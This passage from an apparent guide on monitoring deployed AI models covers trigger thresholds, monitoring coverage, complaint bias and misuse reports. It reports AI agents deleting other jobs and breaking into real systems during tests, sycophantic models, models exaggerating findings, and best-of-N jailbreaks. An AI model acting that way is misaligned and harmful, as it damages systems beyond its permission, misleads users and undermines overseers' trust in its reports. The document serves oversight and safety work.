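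If the threshold is 300 a week and all 100 people who want help with mass harm adopt a published jailbreak, the trigger fires at the end of the third day, after 300 harmful answers. With a threshold of ten, it would fire in under three hours if staff saw the answers as they happened. If only five of the 100 people adopt the method, the count rises to about 38 a week, roughly eleven times the usual number, but never reaches the higher threshold. Triggers that depend on the severity of harm inherently have this fault, because the company doesn't review its argument until a serious incident has happened.

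A company can set a low threshold for a check that takes little effort and higher thresholds for more disruptive action, because no single threshold avoids both failures.

### Three tiers for the chat assistant

All the thresholds and time limits in this table are invented. Any one condition is enough to fire its tier.

| Tier | Conditions | Who decides, and how soon | Default if nobody decides | Record |
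|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check | Staff confirm six to nine harmful answers in a week. Complaints about refusals double in a week. A developer with the same filter supplier has an incident. An employee submits a written concern about a claim. | The editor of the safety argument, within five working days | The case moves to tier 2. | The claims considered, and the reason for closing the case or moving it up |
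| 2. Review the claim | Staff confirm ten or more harmful answers in a week. A way round the safeguards is still open on the eighth day. Monitors miss over 5 percent of a day's conversations. Staff find that evidence for a claim was wrong. | The head of safety, within 48 hours | The company reopens the claim and holds back new releases that depend on it. | The decision on each affected claim, with evidence and any dissent |
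| 3. Restrict, then review | Staff confirm ten or more harmful answers in a day. A published method gets complete answers to half of a standard set of 20 harmful requests. Police or staff find that someone used the assistant to plan an attack. | The executive on call, within four hours | The assistant stops answering questions on the subject concerned. | The time of each step, and the conditions for lifting the restriction |

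Even if nothing were wrong, the count of harmful answers would trigger tier 1 about seven times a year and tier 2 about once every six years. An editor can manage seven short checks a year. The executive on call needs the authority to restrict the product without first asking the person responsible for its sales. The Code similarly suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development.

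The company can test the table on past or imagined events before relying on it. Of the six events traced earlier, the published jailbreak and the police report would go straight to tier 3, and the 36-hour monitoring outage to tier 2. The complaints and the other developer's incident would start in tier 1.

The near miss in internal use is a harder test because one harmful answer is below every numerical threshold. But the employee's written question about the missing alert counts as a concern, so the editor has to answer it. While answering it, she finds the error in the audit behind claim 3, and the case moves to tier 2. Without the doubt trigger, the company would have had no reason to look at the audit.

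The table would miss at least one of the earlier examples. If a supplier began selling a hard-to-get ingredient by mail, none of the conditions would be met unless an employee happened to notice and wrote it down. The company could add a trigger for that ingredient, but it cannot list every such change. It therefore also needs a full review at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, in which someone checks whether each of the argument's assumptions is still true. The company should also adjust the thresholds at this review, when no one is waiting for a decision about a particular event.

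## Establish what use the developer can and cannot see

A trigger can fire only if someone at the company learns of the event. If staff at the invented chat company confirm no harmful answers in a month, the safeguards may be working, or the harmful answers may have gone to customers whose conversations the company cannot read. A month with no confirmed cases is reassuring only to the extent that staff would probably have noticed a failure.

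### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose the company starts selling its model to other businesses, and its monitoring now covers 60 percent of all use and detects half of the failures there. The company therefore catches $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, or 30 percent, of all failures. If staff know of 12 failures, the best estimate of the true number is $12 / 0.3 = 40$. That estimate includes 24 failures in monitored use, half of which the company missed, and 16 elsewhere.

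This estimate assumes that failures are equally common in the use nobody sees. If they are three times as common there, there are 48 unseen cases and 72 in total. That is possible, because someone planning harm has a reason to choose a form of access that leaves no record. But the customers who insist on leaving no record include banks and hospitals, whose staff probably ask for help with weapons less often than the public does. The company cannot settle this from its own logs, so it should report a range.

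Similar arithmetic applies when there are no known cases. Let $d$ be the chance that staff would notice a particular failure. If they notice nothing, the odds that the failure happened are multiplied by $1-d$. A 50 percent chance of a failure then falls to 9 percent if $d$ is 0.9, but only to 41 percent if $d$ is 0.3. At $d = 0.3$, nine failures would have a 4 percent chance of all going unnoticed, so a month with no known cases is fairly good evidence that there were fewer than nine. If $d$ is 0.001, it would take about 3,000 failures for the chance of missing them all to be similarly low.

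Triggers need the same correction. The company set its threshold at ten harmful answers a week, assuming that staff see all of them. If staff see only 30 percent, ten confirmed answers mean about 33 in total. For the trigger to fire at ten in total, the company would have to lower the threshold to three confirmed answers, and the weekly count would then reach it by chance alone about five times a year.

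The company can work out the 60 percent from its traffic records. To estimate the other factor, staff have to plant known failures or read a random sample of conversations that the monitors passed. Monitors also raise false alarms, which matter when counting rare harms. Detection tends to work best on familiar material. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, and 84 percent of them came from matching files against known images. One can infer little from such a total about how much new material went undetected.

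### Eight forms of access

Claim 3, that monitoring covers nearly all use, was true when the company ran only its own app. It is false at 60 percent coverage, and the company should replace it with a separate claim for each form of access.

| Form of access | What the developer can see | Who holds the records, and for how long | Can a fix reach the copies in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Conversations and accounts | The developer, for months or years | Yes, at once |
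| Programming interface (API) | Requests and answers | The developer, often for 30 days | Yes, unless the customer stays on an older version |
| Customers with zero data retention | Results of automated checks | The customer, if anyone | Yes, as above |
| Resale through a cloud provider | Often nothing | The cloud provider, under its own rules | Yes, through the cloud provider |
| Products built on the model | Requests from the product, but little about its users | The product's maker, and the developer in part | The model, but not the product's own instructions and filters |
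| On-device use | Nothing, unless the device sends reports | The user | Only if the device installs an update |
| Internal use | Whatever the developer chooses to log | The developer, for as long as it likes | Yes |
| Open-weight model | Nothing | Whoever runs the model, if anyone | No |

The developer can see use best in its own app. The Stack reported that Anthropic keeps consumers' data for five years unless they opt out of having it used for training. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that consumer ChatGPT plans have never had zero data retention, under which the developer deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them.

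Businesses mostly use the API, through which their software sends requests to the model. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but none for audio transcription. This limits look-back reviews, which search past records for earlier cases of a newly discovered failure. Claim 2 gives the invented company seven days from the first use of a new attack. If staff hear of the attack six weeks after its first use and the logs go back only 30 days, they cannot tell when the seven days began.

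With zero data retention, automated filters can still check each request as it arrives, but some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. In June 2026, Anthropic therefore began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform. Many regulated businesses found this difficult to accept. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic now offers eligible customers zero retention again as a temporary arrangement.

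Both companies have since designed systems that analyze patterns over time without their staff reading the content. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes OpenAI's design, in which the company receives only each alert's category and severity while the customer gets the full details. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing the records in the customer's own cloud account and sending flags directly to the customer's staff. These designs are good for catching a stolen password, which the customer will want to investigate. They are less useful for maintaining a safety argument, because the developer can count alerts but cannot tell whether the model gave a complete answer or whether the attack was new unless the customer shares that information.

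When a cloud company resells a model, the developer may receive no data on how it is used. AWS's *Data retention* says that for most models on Amazon's service, Amazon may keep data to prevent abuse but does not pass it to the model's developer. For Claude Fable 5, the AWS page says that Amazon shares prompts and answers with Anthropic, but Anthropic's page says the data stays with Amazon. One of the pages may be out of date. Whoever maintains the safety argument has to find out which company holds the data, because that determines who could carry out a look-back review.

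If a company builds a medical product on someone else's model, the company knows its users and hears their complaints, but the model's developer sees only requests from one business customer. A fix to the model may not reach the product, because the company can stay on an older version. OpenAI's documentation, for example, still lists several versions from 2025. Faults in on-device models are harder still to fix, because a phone that never installs the update will keep the fault.

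### Internal use

Developers don't log everything their own staff do with a model, though they could. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report, Anthropic's monitoring of internal traffic covers all of the reasoning from common agent software, 25 percent of the high-impact actions by coding agents, 0.2 percent of other traffic in which the model uses tools, and 0.02 percent of everything else. If a monitor detected half of the failures in the 0.2 percent sample, $d$ would be 0.001.

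In one case, an Anthropic employee whose use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. A sub-agent deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm this.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into the real systems of three organizations during tests. The earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and found three incidents involving six of 141,006 runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). Two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusions either, according to The State of AI. The Office of Rep. Casar, a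 member of the US Congress, objects in a letter that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them.

The sampling rates support that objection. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2 percent. If the monitor picked whole runs at random, it had about a 1 percent chance of picking any of the six. The later search worked because Anthropic still had the transcripts. Under a 30-day limit, it would have deleted the April transcripts before anyone looked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced an in-depth analysis of the break-ins a month after the company disclosed them.

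Contractors who rate and test models are also easy to overlook. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on platforms used by about 50,000 contractors, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the absence of flags from those platforms over those eleven months was not evidence that no misuse had occurred.

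Anthropic then had another of its models search the stored conversations. The model flagged 1,197, nearly all from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 from the testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is real evidence against such misuse, but The Next Web doesn't describe staff reading any ordinary conversations that the model hadn't flagged, so the review as described can't show how much the model missed. Anthropic retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely.

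### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer then receives no prompts, answers or count of users. Examples include DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and the recent GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The blogger at rud.is considers GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners, but gives no test results to support this.

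The developer of an open-weight model also cannot recall it. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but those who want the fault will keep the old one. By contrast, when Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models on June 12, 2026, customers lost access that evening, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1, according to Lutkus (2026) in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This Before Using*.

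Users can also remove the safeguards. They can run the model without any filter, and a modest amount of further training can stop it from refusing requests. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to reverse, but Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that a sophisticated attacker with the parameters could plausibly undo that too.

Modified versions of a model make it hard to trace harm to its source. People retrain a model, merge it with another and publish the result under a new name. If police find instructions for a weapon on a suspect's computer, they may not be able to tell which model wrote them, and the original developer may never have tested the version that did.

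No developer could make the invented company's first three claims about an open-weight model. The safety argument for such a model has to rest on something like claim 4, that the model adds little to what is already available. The trial behind that claim has to use a model with its safeguards removed and with the extra training an attacker might give it. The evidence has to be stronger than for a hosted model, because the developer can do very little if the claim later turns out to be false.

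Openness does help produce evidence, because outsiders can study the exact model that people use, repeat each other's tests and publish without the developer's permission. Developers of closed models have relied on in-house teams and approved contractors to find flaws, and an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports that these have proved inadequate for the range of real-world risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes critics' concern that controls on models hold back scientific work as well as useful products. But outside scrutiny mostly reveals what a model can do. It reveals much less about how often people use the model to cause harm, which is the information a developer loses by releasing the parameters.

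### Substitutes for direct observation

Developers can analyze logs without having staff read individual conversations, as Anthropic did in a study of about 400,000 coding sessions from some 235,000 people. The study covered only interactive sessions on the company's own products, so it missed automated use and other companies' products. The method is better at finding common patterns than rare harms, since a summary of thousands of conversations can omit a single dangerous one.

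Deployers, the companies that run products built on a model, can report some of what the developer cannot see. A deployer may know that a patient came to harm after following an answer that looked harmless in the developer's logs. But to report the harm, the deployer has to recognize the model's part in it, and it may fear that reporting will lead to lost customers or a lawsuit.

Public incident databases collect cases from any developer, including cases involving open-weight models, but they depend heavily on what journalists and courts reveal. In September 2026, the newest entries on the AI Incident Database's front page included a police officer's misuse of a license-plate reader, which the press had reported in 2022, and an October 2024 knife attack in Zurich. The indictment revealed almost two years after the attack that the attacker had used ChatGPT in his planning. A rise in entries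 may therefore mean only that the editors added more cases that month, and there is no count of total use from which to calculate an incident rate.

Not all entries are events, either. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, records the publication of a document. Databases are good for learning that a type of failure is possible, which may be enough to fire an external trigger, but they are a poor basis for concluding that it is rare.

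Surveys can reach people whatever form of access they use. They miss harm that people do not know about or cannot connect to an AI system, and no one planning an attack will answer truthfully. Like tests before release, they will also miss rare harms unless they are very large. (What people choose to report is biased in other ways too.)

Testers can try a published jailbreak on 20 public products in an afternoon and learn which are vulnerable, without access to anyone's logs. They won't learn whether anyone has used the jailbreak, and they can't reach internal tools or private deployments. For the invented company, such tests would be a good check on customers that keep no records, provided the tests use those customers' settings.

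### Reporting beyond frontier models

In October 2026, the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University published a memo on New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the largest AI models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) summarizes the memo's five arguments.

The law defines the models it covers by the resources used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that this definition cannot account for agents, whose risk depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where people deploy them. They also argue that open weights prevent developers from observing incidents, so reporting should extend to every company that supplies or deploys a model. They cite a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Because the models ran locally, the worm would send no requests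 that a developer could log or block.

Their other arguments concern the quality of reports. Reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and no method reliably prevents this. There are no common standards for reporting or analyzing incidents. The law also gives some organizations a reason to avoid reporting. Matias and Zhang would counter this by making reports easier to file and setting strict rules on conflicts of interest.

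In the earlier arithmetic, reporting along the supply chain would increase the share of use that someone can see, and better standards would increase the share of failures that they recognize. The proposal is strongest for businesses that deploy agents, since they have records and a regulator can find them. It would help less with a person who downloads a model and misuses it at home, because nobody else in the chain sees what happens. Even good reports will not help much if no one connects them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when an incident should go beyond national authorities. The framework it proposes includes a check on whether the incident belongs to a wider pattern.

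## Read user feedback and complaints as biased evidence

A developer can receive complaints even from people whose conversations it can't read, such as patients who use a medical product built on its model. Ratings are more common, because many chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer. But both come only from people who chose to send them, and that choice depends on what they noticed, how they felt about it and what they had read in the news.

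### Who complains and who does not

Most people who suffer harm never report it. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which a median of 94 percent of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Even for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, the share may be as high as 96 percent.

*Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report adverse reactions. The most common reason, found in ten studies, was that patients did not recognize the reaction or did not know they could report it. In six studies, patients assumed that only safe drugs reach the market. Better-educated people were more likely to report in all three studies that found a link with education. Chatbot users may behave differently, but a developer should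 expect to hear too little from people who find it hard to write a complaint.

Publicity raises the number of complaints. If 6 percent of harmed users normally complain and a news story raises that to 12 percent, complaints double while the harm stays the same. Drug safety specialists call this notoriety bias, and it can also affect reports about similar products. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug. After its withdrawal, other drugs of the same class could receive more reports of the same muscle damage. A chat company should likewise expect more complaints after an incident at a competitor. Staff still have to read them, because some will describe real harm that people had not previously connected with the product.

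Organised complaints also inflate the count. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists legal cases and patient support programs among the influences on reporting, and notes that several people may report the same event. Staff should count each event once, but they shouldn't dismiss a complaint because a lawyer or a campaign helped to write it, since some people would never have complained without that help.

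Other harms produce no complaint because the user doesn't notice them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They found a small number of users who adopted conspiracy theories that the model endorsed, and who then ended relationships, moved house or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of these users still believed the theory and expressed no regret.

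Harmful answers can get higher ratings, because people enjoy some of the answers that harm them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Some of them talked to a chatbot that the researchers had made sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and took their side. Those participants scored themselves 25 percent higher on being in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the answers 9 percent higher in quality. The ratings left out the other person in the quarrel, who may have lost an apology. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary use, where conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than average.

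A single detailed complaint can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for. Complaints alone cannot measure how often it happens, because that requires counting all the failures and all the uses. Classifying a random sample of conversations gives a much better estimate. According to a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic did this in 2026 and found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 38 percent of those about spirituality.

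### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' ratings and began withdrawing it four days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and then a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

During reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

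Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, found no serious problem before release, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. In a trial, a small number of real users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so the trial shared a bias with the training and would tend to favor a model that had learned to win approval.

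OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company weighed these concerns against favorable figures and released the update because the trial users had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

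User feedback therefore helped both to cause the problem and to expose it. A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer, but a written complaint can describe what was wrong with one, even when the company has no test for that fault.

OpenAI then changed its release criteria so that problems with personality, reliability, hallucination (making things up) or deception can block a release, even if user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and publish the known limitations of each update. Letting testers' unease stop a release is the most useful of these changes, since it would have applied in April, but OpenAI did not say how much unease would be enough.

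OpenAI did not give up training on ratings. In its first explanation, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Long-term satisfaction would be a better measure if people come to regret bad advice, but it would miss harm that people never notice.

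Later evidence suggests that the problem was wider than one update. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies on 2,000 online forum posts, each by a writer whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 percent of cases. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 included a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all.

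In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. Raine died two weeks before the update, so if the allegation is correct, an earlier version also had a serious fault, which withdrawing the update could not have fixed.

### Comparing the proportions of complaints

Suppose the invented chat company has received 2,000 complaints about its newest version, of which 40 mention encouragement of self-harm. Of 12,000 complaints about its other versions, 60 do. That is 2 percent against 0.5 percent. Drug regulators often compare such proportions using the reporting odds ratio, which divides the odds that a complaint about one product mentions the problem by the same odds for the others:

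$$\text{ROR} = \frac{40/1960}{60/11940} \approx 4.1$$

The 95 percent interval comes from the four counts:

$$\exp\left(\ln 4.06 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{40}+\tfrac{1}{1960}+\tfrac{1}{60}+\tfrac{1}{11940}}\right) \approx 2.7 \text{ to } 6.1$$

A common rule in drug safety is to take notice if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1. This result easily meets both conditions, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Someone should read the 40 complaints, which would take perhaps a day.

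The ratio does not account for how much each version was used, so it does not show that the new version encourages self-harm more often. If the new version handled 60 percent of all conversations, its ratio would still be 4.1, even though it would have drawn fewer than half as many self-harm complaints per conversation as the other versions.

Publicity could also account for it. Suppose 25 of the 40 people wrote only because they had seen a news story about the new version. Without them, the ratio falls to 1.5, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.7, and the company would have no statistical reason to investigate. Or the company may have promoted the new version as a companion for lonely people, and so drawn more users who were already thinking about self-harm.

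The ratio also depends on complaints about everything else. If the new version were more pleasant and drew only 1,000 complaints, the same 40 self-harm complaints would give a ratio of 8.3. If a campaign against refusals added 8,000 complaints about the new version, the ratio would drop to 0.8 and the self-harm complaints would no longer stand out. Cutroneo and colleagues call this masking, and they warn against treating an unremarkable ratio as evidence of safety.

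They regard the calculation as a first screening, after which someone with relevant expertise has to review the individual reports. Researchers often skip this review. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that nobody had verified the vast majority of the drug-safety signals published from such analyses.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2007, the US car safety regulator decided not to investigate a fault that later proved deadly, partly because the complaint rate looked normal. The ignition switch in several General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, eventually recalling 8.7 million in the United States, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

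The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had received complaints about the switch since 2003. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) describes what happened to them. In September 2003, a driver reported that a Saturn Ion's engine had shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. Contractors filed this under "Unknown or Other" and under headlight switches. In June 2005, the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent the agency a letter that correctly blamed the ignition switch and called it "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one". GM's reports of the fault were filed under engine cooling in one case and electrical faults in another.

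In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash searched NHTSA's public website, found five complaints about Cobalts switching off, and concluded that the same fault had probably stopped the air bags from deploying. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the trooper's report that year, and neither noted the connection between the fault and the air bags.

That September, a member of the agency's screening staff proposed investigating the air bags, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. An air bag specialist argued against it because the Cobalt and Ion had about as many air bag complaints per car as similar models. The panel declined in November without recording why. It asked for someone to monitor the problem, but the person assigned left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2010 another screener reconsidered the proposal and dropped it because the complaint rate was falling.

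The specialist compared only complaints about air bags. The complaints that explained the air bag problem were about stalling, and the agency had filed those elsewhere. Complaints were also a poor guide to severity. In a 2011 comparison of 22 vehicles, the Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints but fourth for deaths and second for injuries in reports from manufacturers. Of the 9,266 complaints that NHTSA received about the recalled vehicles before the recall, only three mentioned a death.

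NHTSA received 214 complaints a day in 2013. By 2014, one employee was screening about 330 a day, deciding on each within seconds and setting about 90 percent aside. The auditors do not explain the increase, but publicity about the recall is a more likely cause than a sudden decline in the safety of American cars. They also did not examine whether GM had told the regulator everything it knew. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) likewise found that the agency had missed opportunities to identify the defect.

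### A routine for handling complaints

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. Several of them, including quality checks on screening, written reasons for decisions and a named person for each monitored problem, would also suit an AI company. The invented company could use this routine:

1. Sample the complaints. Staff read every one that alleges death, injury or self-harm, plus a random 200 of the rest each week. If one in 100 of the rest is serious, the sample has an 87 percent chance of including at least one.
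2. Classify each complaint by what happened, whatever category the user chose. Allow several labels, merge duplicates, and search older complaints for the same event under other labels.
3. Verify the complaint against the logs before they expire. Mark it as confirmed, contradicted or impossible to check, and do not count the last group as false alarms.
4. Trace confirmed failures to the claims in the safety argument. Record a reason for closing each case. If the decision is to monitor it, name the person responsible and the date of the next review.

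Suppose staff apply this to the 40 complaints about self-harm. Eight are duplicates, and 12 come from customers who keep no records. The logs for the other 20 show that the assistant encouraged self-harm in nine conversations. In the remaining 11 it suggested a helpline, and the user resented the suggestion. The company now knows that the failure is real. To learn how common it is, staff would have to classify a random sample of conversations from the new version and the old ones. (Whether the rate is rising needs a separate test.)

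When they trace the nine cases, they find that none of the argument's four claims mentions self-harm, because the company wrote it about people planning mass harm. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 had a similar gap. They focused on malicious users and did not measure sycophancy. The company's argument needs a new claim about users in distress, with its own evidence. A high average rating would not be good evidence, since a user in despair may give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

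## Use misuse reports and newly published attacks as evidence

People who use a chatbot to plan a crime don't report that it helped them, so the developer has to find such misuse itself or hear about it from someone else. The largest developers publish some of what they find in threat reports. A typical case describes who was probably responsible, what they used the model for and how many people or organizations they targeted. It also includes the company's response, usually banning accounts and improving a filter.

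### How developers find the cases

Safety filters sometimes alert staff to misuse. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety filter blocked a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Staff looked further because the work was planned for a military institute, and found an unauthorized platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, also includes cases that staff found by searching for weapons development.

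Other cases begin with an outside tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities. Anthropic found their accounts through press reports and privately shared information.

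Google can also see attacks from the victims' side, because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on that work and on data from Google's own model, Gemini. In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believes someone used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown software flaw. According to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which quotes Fortune, Google does not think the attackers used Gemini. Google would probably never have found the case from Gemini's logs alone.

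Whoever maintains a safety argument should record how staff learned of each case, because outside reports can help estimate how much misuse the monitors miss. Suppose the invented company's monitors find 20 misuse cases in a year. Outsiders independently report ten cases, four of which the monitors had already found. This suggests that the monitors catch about 40 percent of all cases, for a total of $20 / 0.4 = 50$. The company knows of 26, so about 24 remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough because it relies on only ten outside reports, and it is probably too low because both groups are more likely to notice large, noisy operations.

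### Two cases from 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude analyzed the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts, and the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a filter for this type of activity.

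The case clearly disproves any claim that the safeguards would block this kind of crime. It also weakens any claim that the model adds little to what criminals can already do, since Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could have the impact of a whole team.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed in November. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about 30 organizations, and it confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them.

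The monitors detected the campaign only after the group had broken into several organizations. Anthropic gave no date for the first use of Claude in the campaign, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took or use the case to test a deadline like the seven days in claim 2.

People still did much of the work. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team. He said the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which humans did, and estimated that the campaign would have needed about ten people without Claude. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check them. The article reports that the group breached at least 30 organizations, but Anthropic gave that figure for targets, so it is safer to take numbers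 from the original report.

### Cases from 2026

OpenAI reported the first of these cases, and Anthropic reported the others. The right-hand column applies the invented assistant's claims about blocking, repair and monitoring to other kinds of harm.

| Case | Reported scale | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Scam network in Cambodia | Possibly hundreds of targets; total losses unknown | Monitoring: the lead came from another company. |
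| Dating apps that passed off AI personas as people | Over 4,700 personas and at least 25,000 users in two weeks | Monitoring: no single conversation revealed the deception, so scanning each one separately would not have been enough. |
| Attacks on European political parties and media | About 140,000 records from one platform, including political opinions | Repair: the campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys. |
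| Missile developers in Yemen | Three weapons programs and one test firing, which apparently failed | Blocking: the safeguards stopped many requests but not all. |
| Phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service | About 25 million SIM cards | Repair: the ban stopped further development with Claude, but the finished system does not need Claude. |
| Copying of Claude's abilities by Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges between May and July | Repair: after Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another. |

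The scale of an operation can be a poor guide to how much the model helped. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed almost 100 articles under false names. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level. But the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that local employees who did not know whom they were working for produced much of the campaign's published research. The campaign might have had much the same effect without ChatGPT.

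### What a threat report can and cannot support

A confirmed case of misuse shows that the safeguards failed at least once, which disproves a claim such as "the model will not help anyone do this". One such case may not disprove claim 1 of the invented argument, which allows for a few failures.

Threat reports can't show how often safeguards fail, because they don't give the total number of attempts. Seventeen victims could result from a failure rate of one in a hundred attempts or one in a million. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, and says they are not typical misuse.

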